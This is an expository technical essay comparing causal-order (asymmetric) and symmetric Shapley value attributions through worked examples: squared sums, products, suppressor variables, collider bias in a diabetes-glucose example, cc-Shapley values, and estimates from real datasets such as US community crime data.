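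The threshold of 0.41 is specific to the square of a sum. If the target is the square of a difference, T = (X1 − X2)², the same formulas hold with −ρ in place of ρ, so a strong positive correlation makes the effect larger. With ρ = 0.9, either feature alone explains 0.0002 of a total variance of 0.08, and the feature added second gets the remaining 0.0798, about 400 times as much. The features are nearly interchangeable, but the target depends on the small difference between them, as in the example of the coin and its imperfect copy.

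### A causal version of the example

In the original example neither feature causes the other, so an analyst would have no causal reason to put X1 first. Kelen and colleagues therefore add a version in which X1 does cause X2:

X2 = X1 + 2Y, T = (X1 + X2)²,

where Y is a standard normal variable independent of X1. They write that this results in "the same incorrect contributions" as before. The credits are indeed the same. Since X1 + X2 = 2X1 + 2Y, the target is (2X1 + 2Y)², which is the original example with Y in place of X2. X1 comes first and gets 32. Once X1 is known, learning X2 amounts to learning Y, so X2 gets the remaining 96.

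Kelen and colleagues don't calculate what X2 would explain alone, but their definitions are enough to work it out:

- X2 has variance 1 + 4 = 5, and the sum 2X1 + 2Y has variance 8.
- The covariance of the sum with X2 is 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 6.
- The best guess of the sum given X2 is therefore (6/5)X2 = 1.2X2, and the variance left over is 8 − 1.2 · 6 = 0.8.
- Hence E[T | X2] = 1.44X2² + 0.8.
- X2² has variance 2 · 5² = 50, so L(X2) = 1.44² · 50 = 103.68.

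X2 gets 96 when introduced second, less than the 103.68 it would get as the only predictor. The interaction term is 128 − 32 − 103.68 = −7.68. In this version, introducing the root cause, X1, first raises its credit from 28.16 under symmetric Shapley values to 32, as intended.

X2 still gets three times as much credit as X1. Kelen and colleagues are right that an immediate cause can take most of the credit in a causal order, but here X2 gets more because it is the better predictor. It contains Y, which X1 doesn't, and it also carries a good deal of information about X1. Y alone would explain only 32, so it does gain from coming second, but it isn't one of the features.

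A somewhat larger contribution from Y reverses the result. With X2 = X1 + 3Y, the target is (2X1 + 3Y)², with variance 2 · 13² = 338. X1 again gets 32, and X2 gets the remaining 306. X2 alone would explain 292.82, so it gains a little by coming second. The reversal occurs when the coefficient of Y is about 2.41.

The effect is clearer when the causal link is weak. Let

X2 = 0.2X1 + √0.96 · Y, T = (X1 + X2)².

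X2 then has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2 with X1, as in one row of the table above. Either feature alone explains 4.15 of the total variance of 11.52. With X1 first, X1 gets 4.15 and X2 gets 7.37. Symmetric Shapley values would give each feature 5.76.

X1 is the root cause. Increasing it by 1 also raises X2 by 0.2, so the sum X1 + X2 rises by 1.2. Increasing X2 by 1 raises the sum by only 1. By this measure X1 has more influence on the sum, but under the causal order it receives little more than half as much credit as X2.

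This result requires X1 to influence the target directly. If the target were X2², the variables would form a chain, like season, temperature and bicycle rentals, and X2 could not receive more credit when introduced second than when used alone.

### Probabilities

Squaring is only one of the nonlinear functions that can be applied to a sum. Most classifiers compute a score and then convert it into a probability with another, the S-shaped logistic function. Kelen and colleagues warn that explaining the probabilities can produce effects like those in the squared sum, even if the score is purely additive.

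Suppose a disease has two independent risk factors, each present in half of the population, and each multiplies the odds of the disease by 9. If the odds are 1 to 81 with neither factor, they are 1 to 9 with one and 1 to 1 with both. The probabilities are then about 0.012, 0.1 and 0.5. The second factor adds 0.4 to the probability if the first is present, but only about 0.09 if it is absent. Each factor alone explains a variance of 0.015 in the predicted probability, and whichever is introduced second gets 0.021, about 40% more.

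Kelen and colleagues recommend explaining the logarithm of the odds instead, which many classifiers compute as a sum. In this example, each factor adds log 9 to that sum whether or not the other is present, so both get the same credit in either order.

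## The product of two features

In the square of a sum, each feature earns some credit alone because its own square is part of the target. The third example from Kelen and colleagues keeps only the cross term. X1 and X2 are again independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is

T = X1 · X2.

A currency trader's daily profit, for example, is the amount held times the change in the exchange rate, where the amount is negative if the trader has bet on a fall. Someone who knows only the amount knows how much is at stake but not whether the trader made or lost money.

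For someone who knows only X1, the best guess of T is

E[T | X1] = X1 · E[X2] = X1 · 0 = 0.

The guess is the same for every value of X1, so L(X1) = 0, and by symmetry L(X2) = 0. The variance of T is E[X1²] · E[X2²] = 1, so in the order (X1, X2), X1 gets 0 and X2 gets 1, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. The split doesn't depend on how much each feature varies. If X1 had a standard deviation of 10, the variance of T would be 100, and the second feature in the order would still get all of it.

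Exclusive-or, which is also a product if its two values are +1 and −1, gave the same all-or-nothing result. Each coin in that example was independent of the target, but X1 is not independent of the target here. Given X1 = x, the target T is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation |x|. If x is 0.1, T is almost certainly close to zero, and if x is 2, T could easily be 3 or −3. X1 gets no credit for this because explained variance counts only changes in the best guess, which is 0 for every x. If the target were the size of the product, |X1 · X2|, X1 would explain 0.23 of a total variance of 0.59 and X2 would get the other 0.36.

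### Features with nonzero means

The zero credit depends on the zero mean. Suppose both features have mean μ and variance 1, and write them as μ + Z1 and μ + Z2, where Z1 and Z2 have mean 0. Then

T = μ² + μZ1 + μZ2 + Z1Z2.

Knowing X1 now changes the best guess to μ · X1, which has variance μ². The three varying terms of the product are uncorrelated, so the total variance is 2μ² + 1, and the second feature gets the remaining μ² + 1.

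| Mean μ | Stand-alone credit | Credit when second | Second ÷ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no finite ratio |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 25 | 26 | 1.04 |

The interaction term W is 1 in every row. As the mean grows, the features explain more alone and the same interaction matters less.

If the means and variances differ, X2 alone explains μ1²σ2² of the variance, where μ1 and σ1² are the mean and variance of X1, and σ2² is the variance of X2. When X2 comes second, its credit is 1 + σ1²/μ1² times as large. This ratio depends only on how much the first feature varies relative to its mean. For example, the area of a rectangular plot is its length times its width. If the standard deviation of the lengths is about 20% of their mean, the width's credit is about 4% larger when it comes second. If the first feature is a waiting time with an exponential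 distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, the second feature's credit doubles.

Subtracting the mean from a column of data before training a model doesn't change the attributions. The shifted column contains the same information about the same target, so the best guesses are the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, call this property affine scale invariance and consider it desirable. Their example is that a temperature should get the same credit in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The means in the table matter because they are measured from the value that makes the product zero, such as a length of zero for a plot's area.

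When both features are always positive, an analyst can explain the logarithm of the target instead. Since log T = log X1 + log X2, independent features then get the same credit in either order. Kelen and colleagues recommend the same remedy for probabilities. It doesn't work for the trader's profit, because negative numbers have no real logarithm.

### Features that are 0 or 1

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, use a product to argue that measuring each feature alone is not enough. Their features are independent fair coins with values 0 and 1, so the product is 1 only when both coins are 1. They write that each feature has zero stand-alone importance.

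The claim that X1 has zero importance on its own is a slip. The paper defines stand-alone importance as E[T | X1] − E[T]. The product T is 0 when X1 is 0, and it is 1 half the time when X1 is 1, so E[T | X1] is X1/2. Since E[T] is 1/4, the importance is X1/2 − 1/4, which is never zero. The paper's next formula, for what X1 adds once X2 is known, correctly uses X2/2 as the expected value of T given X2, which contradicts the claim of zero importance.

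Each coin explains 1/16 of variance when used alone and 2/16 when introduced second, out of a total of 3/16. The two stand-alone amounts add up to 2/16, so a stand-alone measure misses a third of the variance, and Martin and Haufe's argument holds in a weaker form. The example would work as they intend if the coins had the values −1 and +1.

The ordered credits for single predictions are less one-sided than the averages. With no features known, the expected prediction is 1/4.

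| X1 | X2 | Prediction | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1/4 | −1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/2 |

In the first row, either zero is enough to make the product 0. X2 would get −1/4 as the only predictor, but here it gets nothing because X1 has already made the product 0. This is how the order should work for features that duplicate each other. In the last two rows, X1 doesn't determine the product, and X2 gets the larger share. Within a single model, the early feature can therefore get more credit for some people and the late feature for others.

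If each feature is 1 with probability q, its stand-alone credit is q³(1 − q), and its credit when it comes second is q²(1 − q), 1/q times as much. Suppose a side effect occurs only in patients who take two particular drugs, and one patient in ten takes each drug, independently of the other. Whichever drug comes second in the order gets ten times its stand-alone credit. Unlike with exclusive-or, this ratio grows as the two events become rarer, because one rare event is of little use for predicting a target that requires both.

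### Products of three features

Four years before Kelen and colleagues published their examples, Sundararajan and Najmi had used a fixed order on the product of three features. Their features are independent, and each is 1 with a small probability ε and otherwise 0. They explain the prediction at the point where all three are 1. The expected prediction is ε³ with no features known, and it rises to ε², ε and finally 1 as the analyst reveals them. The credits are the differences:

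- X1 gets ε² − ε³.
- X2 gets ε − ε².
- X3 gets 1 − ε.

With ε = 0.01, these are about 0.0001, 0.0099 and 0.99. As ε goes to zero, they approach the 0, 0 and 1 that Sundararajan and Najmi report, while the Shapley value approaches 1/3 for each feature.

They were correcting an error in an earlier paper by Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, which introduced the popular SHAP method. That paper treated the symmetry axiom as redundant, on the grounds that the other axioms implied it. The fixed order is a counterexample because it satisfies the other axioms but gives three interchangeable features different credit.

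Averaged over the data, the credits follow the same pattern. They are ε⁵(1 − ε), ε⁴(1 − ε) and ε³(1 − ε), so each feature gets 1/ε times as much as the one before it. For fair coins, the ratio is 1 : 2 : 4. For three independent standard normal features, the credits are 0, 0 and 1, because the best guess stays at zero until the last factor is known.

Sundararajan and Najmi also found that the features in a product can get unequal credit even when nobody has chosen an order for them. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value to a neural network one layer at a time. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 and then by x3, Deep SHAP gives half of the credit to x3 and a quarter to each of the others. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 gets half. The function is the same in both cases, and applying the Shapley value to the whole function would give each feature a third.

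### Independence and interaction

Van de Wiel and colleagues expect the order of the features to make no difference when the value function treats them as independent. They write that the independence assumption leads to "identical expressions for the symmetric and asymmetric versions" of the credits.

The remark holds for their linear models. One example is f = β1·G + β2·D, where a gene G and a disease state D both have mean 0. If G enters first, the expected prediction goes from 0 to β1·G. If G enters second, it goes from β2·D to β1·G + β2·D. G adds β1·G in both cases, so its credit doesn't depend on the order or on how the orders are weighted.

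Now let f = G · D, with G and D independent. At G = 2 and D = 1.5, the prediction is 3. If G enters first, the expected prediction stays at 0 because the missing D averages to zero. G therefore gets 0 and D gets 3. Symmetric Shapley values give each feature 1.5.

The remark confuses independence, which describes how the features are distributed, with interaction, which describes how the model combines them. Filling in missing features as if they were independent removes the effect of dependence between them but not the effect of interaction. With two features, each feature's credit is the same in both orders at every point only if the model is a sum of a function of one feature and a function of the other. The mistake doesn't affect the cancer results of van de Wiel and colleagues, who condition on the known features there.

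van de Wiel and colleagues attribute the remark to Frye and colleagues, who don't make it. The closest they come is in describing their census results, where the features placed first got at least their symmetric credit, and strictly more only if they helped to predict a later feature that the model uses directly. As a general rule, this would mean that independent features get the same credit under both methods. The product is a counterexample, since the first feature gets 0 instead of 1/2.

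### Correlated factors

Now let X1 and X2 be jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Knowing X1 gives a best guess of ρX1 for X2, so

E[T | X1] = X1 · ρX1 = ρX1².

This has variance 2ρ², which is the stand-alone credit of either feature. The total variance of T is 1 + ρ², so the second feature gets 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Stand-alone credit | Credit when second | Total variance |
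|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ±0.3 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.09 |
| ±0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| ±0.58 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| ±0.8 | 1.28 | 0.36 | 1.64 |
| ±1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second feature gets more than its stand-alone credit when 1 − ρ² is greater than 2ρ², that is, when |ρ| is below 1/√3, or about 0.58. If X1 causes X2 and their correlation is 0.3, an order that puts the root cause first gives X1 a credit of 0.18, about a third of its Shapley value of 0.545.

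For the square of a sum, the threshold was 0.41. The interaction comes from the same cross term in both cases, but the square also contains X1² and X2², which overlap when the features are correlated. The product lacks these terms, so its features must be more strongly correlated for redundancy to cancel the interaction. The sign of the correlation doesn't matter for the product, because reversing the sign of X2 only reverses the sign of T.

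It does matter for coins with values 0 and 1. With fair coins, the stand-alone credit is (1 + ρ)²/16 and the credit when second is (1 − ρ²)/8, so the effect ends at a correlation of 1/3. No negative correlation ends it. (At ρ = −1 the coins are never both 1, and there is no variance to explain.)

The same is true of normal features whose means are positive. If both have mean μ and variance 1, the interaction term is

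W = 1 − 3ρ² − 2μ²ρ(1 + ρ).

With μ = 1, a correlation of 0.29 is enough to reduce the later feature's extra credit to zero. With μ = 3, where the features are almost never negative, a correlation of about 0.05 is enough. A product is therefore unlikely to give the later feature extra credit when both features are positive and positively correlated.

Negative correlation has the opposite effect. A shop's revenue is price times quantity, and customers usually buy less when the price is higher. Suppose both have mean 3 and variance 1 in suitable units, with a correlation of −0.5. Alone, each explains 2.75 of the total variance of 10.25. If price is introduced first because it affects quantity, quantity gets 7.5, which is 2.7 times its stand-alone credit. The ratio would be only 1.1 if the two were independent. The multiplication contributes little to the excess of 4.75 (the interaction term),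 since 4.5 would remain if revenue were three times the price plus three times the quantity.

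## Linear models in which one feature cancels the other's noise

In the shop example, nearly all of the later feature's extra credit would remain if revenue were a weighted sum of price and quantity instead of their product. A later feature can therefore gain credit even in a linear model, which has no products or squares of features.

Kelen and colleagues give a much more extreme linear case as their fourth example. Let A and B be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

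X1 = 0.1A + B, X2 = 0.1A − B, T = A.

Each feature is mostly noise, B, with a little of the target mixed in. Adding the two features cancels B and leaves 0.2A, so T = 5X1 + 5X2. Balanced audio cables work similarly. Their two wires carry the signal with opposite signs but pick up the same interference, which cancels when the receiver subtracts one wire's voltage from the other's.

X1 has a variance of 0.01 + 1 = 1.01 and a covariance of 0.1 with T. When the variables are jointly normal, the best prediction of T from X1 is linear, and the variance it explains is the squared covariance divided by the variance of X1, or 0.01/1.01 = 0.0099. X2 alone explains the same amount. Together they explain all of T's variance, which is 1, so the first feature in the order gets about 1% of the credit and the second gets about 99%, exactly 100 times what it would get alone. The Shapley value gives each feature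 half.

The result depends on how strong the signal is relative to the noise. If c replaces 0.1 in both features, each explains c²/(1 + c²) alone and 1/(1 + c²) when it comes second.

| Signal weight c | Stand-alone credit | Credit when second | Second ÷ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

With c above 1, what the features share is mostly signal, and they are redundant in the usual way.

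Kelen and colleagues call their example "quite unnatural", because both features have to contain the same dominant noise, and they detected nothing like it in their datasets. If each feature had its own independent noise instead of B, the second would get slightly less credit than it would alone. The perfect cancellation is also fragile. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature reduces what the pair explains from 100% to 67%, and a standard deviation of 0.5 reduces it to 7%. The ratio of the second feature's credit to its stand-alone credit falls more slowly, and is still eight in the last case.

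### The condition for two correlated features

Now take any linear model with two features,

T = β1X1 + β2X2 + noise,

where the noise is independent of both features. Each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The best linear guess of X2 from X1 is ρX1, so the best linear guess of T from X1 is (β1 + β2ρ)X1. This gives

- L(X1) = (β1 + β2ρ)²
- L(X2) = (β2 + β1ρ)²
- L(X1, X2) = β1² + β2² + 2β1β2ρ.

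Subtracting the first two from the third leaves

W = −2β1β2ρ − ρ²(β1² + β2²).

The second term is never positive, so W can be positive only if β1β2ρ is negative. That product is negative when the features are positively correlated and have coefficients of opposite sign, or when they are negatively correlated and have coefficients of the same sign. In both cases the two parts of the prediction, β1X1 and β2X2, tend to cancel. Someone who sees only one feature can't tell how much of its effect the other has cancelled.

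The correlation must also be weaker than 2|β1β2|/(β1² + β2²). If the coefficients are equal in size, this limit is 1, so any correlation of the right sign is weak enough. The limit falls to 0.8 if one coefficient is twice the size of the other, and to about 0.2 if it is ten times the size. Above the limit, the feature with the smaller coefficient provides more information as a proxy for the other feature than through its own effect.

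König, Günther and von Luxburg split W into a pure interaction minus a term for dependence, which also explained the square of a sum. A linear model has no pure interaction, so W is positive here because the covariance of β1X1 and β2X2 is negative enough to make the dependence term negative.

A cause that triggers its own remedy fits this pattern. Large fires do more damage and also bring more fire engines, which reduce the damage. Suppose fire size has a coefficient of 1 and the number of engines has a coefficient of −0.6, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. Alone, the number of engines explains 0.04 of the variance, and its coefficient is positive because more engines go with more damage. When fire size comes first, as the cause, the number of engines gets 0.13, more than three times as much, and its coefficient is correctly negative. Fire size, the root cause, gets 0.27, which is again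 less than its Shapley value, here 0.32, but the engines' larger credit reflects their effect more accurately than their stand-alone credit did.

For more than two features, *Multiple Linear Regression and Correlation* (2021) gives the difference between R², the share of variance that all the features explain together, and the sum of the shares that they explain alone:

R² − Σri² = rᵀΘ⁻¹r − rᵀr.

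Here r lists each feature's correlation with the target, and Θ is the matrix of correlations among the features. The credits, measured as shares of the target's variance, add up to R² in any order, so if this difference is positive, every order gives at least one feature more credit than it gets alone.

### Suppressor variables

Statisticians knew about this effect long before anyone applied the Shapley value to machine learning. According to *Suppression situations in psychological research* (1991), P. Horst noticed in 1941 that a variable uncorrelated with the outcome can improve a prediction if it is correlated with other predictors. Horst called such variables suppressors because they suppress the irrelevant variance in those predictors.

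*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives perhaps the simplest example. One feature is x1 = s + d, where s is the target and d is a disturbance, and the other is x2 = d. The model x1 − x2 recovers s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, suggest that the features matter equally, although x2, the suppressor, contains no information about s. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) uses a more general version that multiplies the signal and the disturbance by arbitrary coefficients, so the suppressor's weight can be larger than the informative feature's. The paper uses this to dispute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret.

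If s and d both have variance 1, x1 alone explains half of the target and x2 alone explains nothing. In the order (x1, x2), each gets a credit of 1/2. In the order (x2, x1), the suppressor x2 gets 0 and x1 gets 1. A feature independent of the target can never make W negative, because its stand-alone credit is zero. In Kelen and colleagues' example, each feature carries a little signal and also suppresses the other's noise.

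Suppressors can be ordinary features. *Explainable AI needs formalization* describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is high. Lighting can play the same role in image classification. The paper describes suppressors as widespread in real data, whereas Kelen and colleagues consider their own example unnatural. Both can be right because a suppressor usually removes part of the noise from one feature, while the pair of features in Kelen and colleagues' example removes all the noise from both.

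In 1974 Anthony Conger widened Horst's definition to include any variable that increases another's regression weight, even if it is correlated with the outcome. This condition is weaker than W > 0. For example, with β1 = −0.1, β2 = 1 and ρ = 0.5, adding X1 raises the weight of X2 from 0.95 to 1, but the credit of X2 falls from 0.90 when X2 is used alone to 0.75 when it comes second.

The condition W > 0 appears in Hamilton's *Correlated Variables Are Not Always Redundant* (1987). Hamilton corrected a textbook's claim that, when predictors are correlated, R² is at most the sum of their squared correlations with the outcome. He showed that R² exceeds this sum exactly when the second variable explains more after the first than it does alone. He constructed fifteen data points in which x1 has no correlation with the outcome and x2 has a squared correlation of 0.19, but together they predict the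 outcome perfectly. If x1 comes first, it gets 0 credit and x2 gets 1; if x2 comes first, it gets 0.19 and x1 gets 0.81. Hamilton warned against the common advice to drop all but one of a group of correlated variables before fitting a model, since this could discard the whole relationship.

Shieh (2001), in *The Inequality Between the Coefficient of Determination and the Sum of Squared...*, found that two features with correlation ρ can together explain at most 1/(1 − |ρ|) times the sum of the variance each explains alone. This maximum is a factor of 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and a factor of 10 at 0.9. Kelen and colleagues' pair has a correlation of −0.98 and reaches the maximum, a factor of 50.5.

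Shieh also calculated how often the effect arises by chance. If neither feature has a real relation to the target, a sample will still show a positive W half of the time, for any nonzero correlation between the features. A positive W in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence that one feature removes noise from the other.

R² is submodular, meaning it has diminishing returns, if the amount a feature adds never grows when other features enter before it. *Submodularity in Statistics* (2015) equates submodularity with the absence of conditional suppressors, which are variables that act as suppressors once certain others are in the model. When R² is submodular, no feature can get more credit in any order than it gets alone. R² is far from submodular in Kelen and colleagues' example, where either feature adds almost nothing if it enters first and almost everything if it enters second. Restricting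 the model to a sum of single-feature functions doesn't prevent this, because 5X1 + 5X2 is already such a sum.

### Breakfast and diabetes

In the cases so far, the later feature's extra credit looked like a defect of the order, except perhaps for the fire engines. Martin and Haufe have an example in which it looks right. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose G to find out whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0), but the patient has eaten breakfast. With C for the carbohydrates in the breakfast,

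G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + U.

C has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, U is noise with standard deviation 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. C is independent of Y, so breakfast alone does not help predict the disease.

The variance of G has three parts. Breakfast contributes 0.4² · 25² = 100, diabetes contributes 40² · 0.15 · 0.85 = 204, and the noise contributes 100. The best linear predictor of Y from G explains a share of the variance of Y equal to the fraction of the variance of G that comes from diabetes. For G alone, this is 204/404, or 50.5%. Once C is known, the analyst can subtract the effect of breakfast from G, which reduces its variance to 304 and raises the share to 204/304, or 67.1%.

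| How the features enter | Credit of C | Credit of G |
|---|---|---|
| Each as the only predictor | 0% | 50.5% |
| C first | 0% | 67.1% |
| G first | 16.6% | 50.5% |
| Both orders equally (Shapley) | 8.3% | 58.8% |

Breakfast affects glucose, so the causal order is (C, G). Breakfast then gets no credit and glucose gets all of it, 16.6 percentage points more than it would get alone. Martin and Haufe judge asymmetric Shapley values "well-behaved" here. Kelen and colleagues had objected that giving a feature more credit because it comes later "goes directly against the intuition of the ordering".

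The two papers use the order for different purposes. Kelen and colleagues are looking for root causes of the target and want early features to keep their share. In the diabetes example, the target is a cause of the glucose reading, and neither feature causes the target. The aim is to find which measurement indicates the disease, and a glucose reading indicates it more reliably when the doctor knows what the patient ate. Giving the extra credit to breakfast would suggest that breakfast is related to diabetes.

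The ordinary Shapley value could lead a careless reader to conclude, wrongly, that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Suppose two patients each have a glucose reading of 135, which on its own gives a 37% probability of diabetes. The probability rises to 99% for a patient who ate a light breakfast (C = 35), because the food can't account for the reading, and falls to 3% for one who ate a heavy breakfast (C = 85). At the same glucose reading, more carbohydrates therefore lower the predicted probability of diabetes.

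Martin and Haufe trace this to collider bias. A collider is a variable with two causes, as glucose is here. Even if the causes are independent, they become associated among patients with the same glucose level. Among patients with the same high reading, those who ate less are more likely to have diabetes. Kim (2019) also studied the causal structure behind Horst's suppressors and found them equivalent to instrumental variables. Economists use an instrumental variable to shift another variable when it has no link of its own to the outcome. Breakfast fits this description because it changes glucose but has no link of its own to diabetes.

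Breakfast affects glucose, so the causal order is (C, G), which gives the suppressor no credit. Causal knowledge doesn't always determine the order. Suppose one microphone records a person speaking over the hum of an engine, and a second records only the hum. Neither recording causes the other, so both orders are allowed, and the asymmetric value equals the ordinary Shapley value. If speech and hum have equal variance, the second microphone gets a quarter of the credit for predicting the speech.

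### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe propose a method of their own, causal context Shapley or cc-Shapley values. It averages over the same sets of features as the Shapley value, with the same weights, but changes how the other features enter. The contribution of Xj in the context of a set S is

E[Y | Xj, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)].

The operation do(S) sets the features in S by intervention, which cuts them off from their usual causes. Xj is only observed, whereas the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues intervene on both S and Xj.

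Breakfast's contribution in the context of glucose is what knowing C adds when the doctor sets the glucose level directly, perhaps with an infusion. The level then carries no information about diabetes or breakfast, and C still carries none about Y, so C adds 0. Glucose's contribution in the context of breakfast is what knowing G adds when the doctor prescribes the breakfast. Prescribing breakfast has the same result as observing it, so G adds as much as it does in the order (C, G). Overall, C gets 0, and G gets the average of what it adds alone and what it adds after C. Breakfast still helps to interpret glucose, but glucose gets the credit for that help. Martin and Haufe prove that any feature gets 0 in the same way if all its paths to the target in the causal graph are blocked.

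The credits for the two patients, whose probability of diabetes starts at 0.15 before anything is known, are as follows.

| Method | C, light breakfast | G, light breakfast | C, heavy breakfast | G, heavy breakfast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C first | 0 | +0.84 | 0 | −0.12 |
| G first | +0.62 | +0.22 | −0.34 | +0.22 |
| Shapley | +0.31 | +0.53 | −0.17 | +0.05 |
| cc-Shapley | 0 | +0.53 | 0 | +0.05 |

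Martin and Haufe acknowledge that cc-Shapley values generally violate the efficiency axiom, because Xj and the features in S are no longer treated equally. The last row shows this for the patient with the heavy breakfast. The two measurements together lower the probability of diabetes from 0.15 to 0.03, but the cc-Shapley credits add up to +0.05, so a reader would think the evidence had made diabetes more likely. The order (C, G) also gives breakfast zero credit, and its credits add up to the actual change of −0.12.

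Kelen and colleagues' example makes the loss much worse. If A and B cause the two features, as the equations suggest, setting X2 by intervention breaks its link with both, and X1 adds only what it would add alone. Each feature then gets about 1% of the variance although the pair predicts the target perfectly. (Martin and Haufe assume that there are no hidden common causes such as B, so the example lies outside the cases they intended.)

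Martin and Haufe's method does protect features from collider bias in larger systems. They generated 3,000 random linear systems of nine variables and compared the regression coefficient of one feature with and without a second feature as context. When the second feature was mainly a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient a lot, while intervening on it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. In another simulation, body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, and both affect two blood sugar measurements. The Shapley values made a high index look protective. The cc-Shapley value of the index equaled its contribution when used alone, which is also the credit it gets from an order that puts causes first.

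Whether the credit for breakfast is an error depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Martin and Haufe fault the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues for giving carbohydrates negative relevance. But those values describe the model's output, and the model does lower its estimate when C is higher. This would be useful to an engineer checking which inputs the model needs, but not to a doctor asking what indicates diabetes.

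### When the target causes the features

Martin and Haufe object that asymmetric Shapley values treat two chains inconsistently. In the first, X affects M and M affects the target Y, so the causal order is (X, M) and X gets its stand-alone credit. In the second, Y affects M and M affects X, so the order is (M, X) and X gets no credit, because M already contains all the information that X provides about Y.

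Suppose all three variables are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation across each link is 0.6. The two chains then produce the same distribution of data. At X = 1 and M = 1, the prediction is 0.6 in both, but the credits differ because they depend on the direction of the arrows.

| Chain | Method | Credit of X | Credit of M | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → M → Y | Causal order | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
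| X → M → Y | cc-Shapley | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Y → M → X | Causal order | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Y → M → X | cc-Shapley | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

The causal-order rows differ because the rule that Frye and colleagues proposed puts ancestors first. This order favours the feature furthest from the target when the features cause the target, and the feature nearest to it when the target causes them. The rule therefore helps an analyst find root causes only in the first case.

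The cc-Shapley credit of X is the same in both chains, which is the consistency Martin and Haufe want, but the credit of M differs. In the second chain, the analyst learns nothing about M or Y by intervening on X, so M keeps its full stand-alone credit of 0.60 while X gets 0.18 for information that M already contains. The credits add up to 0.18 more than the prediction because the method counts redundant information twice here, whereas it left out part of the evidence for the patient with the heavy breakfast.

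## What has been measured on real data

In the examples so far, an equation or a table specified the distribution of the data, so the credits could be calculated. With real data, an analyst has to estimate them. One way is to train one model on X1, another on X2 and a third on both, then measure how much of the target's variance each explains on fresh data. The three results give the interaction term W and the credits in either order.

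Kelen and colleagues did this with four public datasets and one from a mobile network. Their models are gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each trained on the errors of the trees before it. They trained a separate model for each set of features they needed, using 80% of the rows for training, 10% for validation and the last 10% to measure the explained variance.

| Data | Target | Features | Rows | Rows for testing |
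|---|---|---|---|---|
| US communities | Violent crime rate | 124 | 2,215 | about 220 |
| Air in five Chinese cities | Fine-particle pollution | 14 | 262,920 | about 26,300 |
| Superconductors | Critical temperature | 81 | 21,263 | about 2,100 |
| Garment workers | Productivity | 14 | 1,197 | about 120 |
| Mobile network | Download speed | 78 | 19,343,000 | about 1.9 million |

### Young people and unmarried men

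The crime data combine the 1990 US census with a police survey and crime figures from 1995. Kelen and colleagues picked two features, the share of residents aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who have never married. Age alone explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime and the never-married share alone explains 9.22%, which adds up to 16.80%. Together they explain 22.70%, so W is 5.90 percentage points, even though the features' correlation of 0.79 would suggest a good deal of redundancy.

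| How the features enter | Credit of age | Credit of marriage |
|---|---|---|
| Each as the only predictor | 7.58% | 9.22% |
| Age first | 7.58% | 15.12% |
| Marriage first | 13.48% | 9.22% |
| Both orders equally (Shapley) | 10.53% | 12.17% |

Age receives 1.8 times as much credit when introduced second as when introduced first, and marriage receives 1.6 times as much. A causal order would presumably put age first, since young men are less likely to have married. In that order, age gets 7.58%, less than its Shapley value of 10.53%. If the estimates are right, they rule out the simplest causal account, in which age affects crime only through marriage. Under that account, age would add nothing to a model that already uses marriage, and W would be −7.58 points.

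The excess seems to come from an interaction between the two features rather than from one cancelling the other's noise. If crime rose in a straight line with each feature, a linear model of both would explain only about 9.6% of the variance. The best additive model that Kelen and colleagues trained on the pair explained 10.83%, so more than half of the 22.70% comes from an interaction. In the terms of König and colleagues, the pure interaction (11.87 points) is larger than the redundancy (5.97 points).

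Kelen and colleagues don't say what the interaction is. One possibility is that a high share of unmarried men means something different in a student town than in a community with an ordinary mix of ages.

### Sources of error in the crime estimate

The test set contains only about 220 communities, and Kelen and colleagues give no error bars for the pair. For normally distributed data, an explained share of 22.7% measured on 220 cases has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as W. The error in W could be smaller, because all three measurements use the same communities and some of the error cancels, or larger, because crime rates are skewed. Repeating the analysis on other random splits would show how much W varies.

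The pair is also an illustration taken from 7,626 possible pairs, and the paper doesn't explain how it was chosen. If it was chosen for its large W, the estimate is probably too high, because the largest of many noisy estimates is usually large partly by chance.

Error can also come from a single-feature model that predicts worse than it could, which makes the stand-alone credit too low and W too high by the same amount. In the air-quality data, Kelen and colleagues found that some additive models had a positive W that one of their theorems rules out. They traced this to poorly trained single-feature models, and these values disappeared when they used the corresponding parts of the two-feature models instead.

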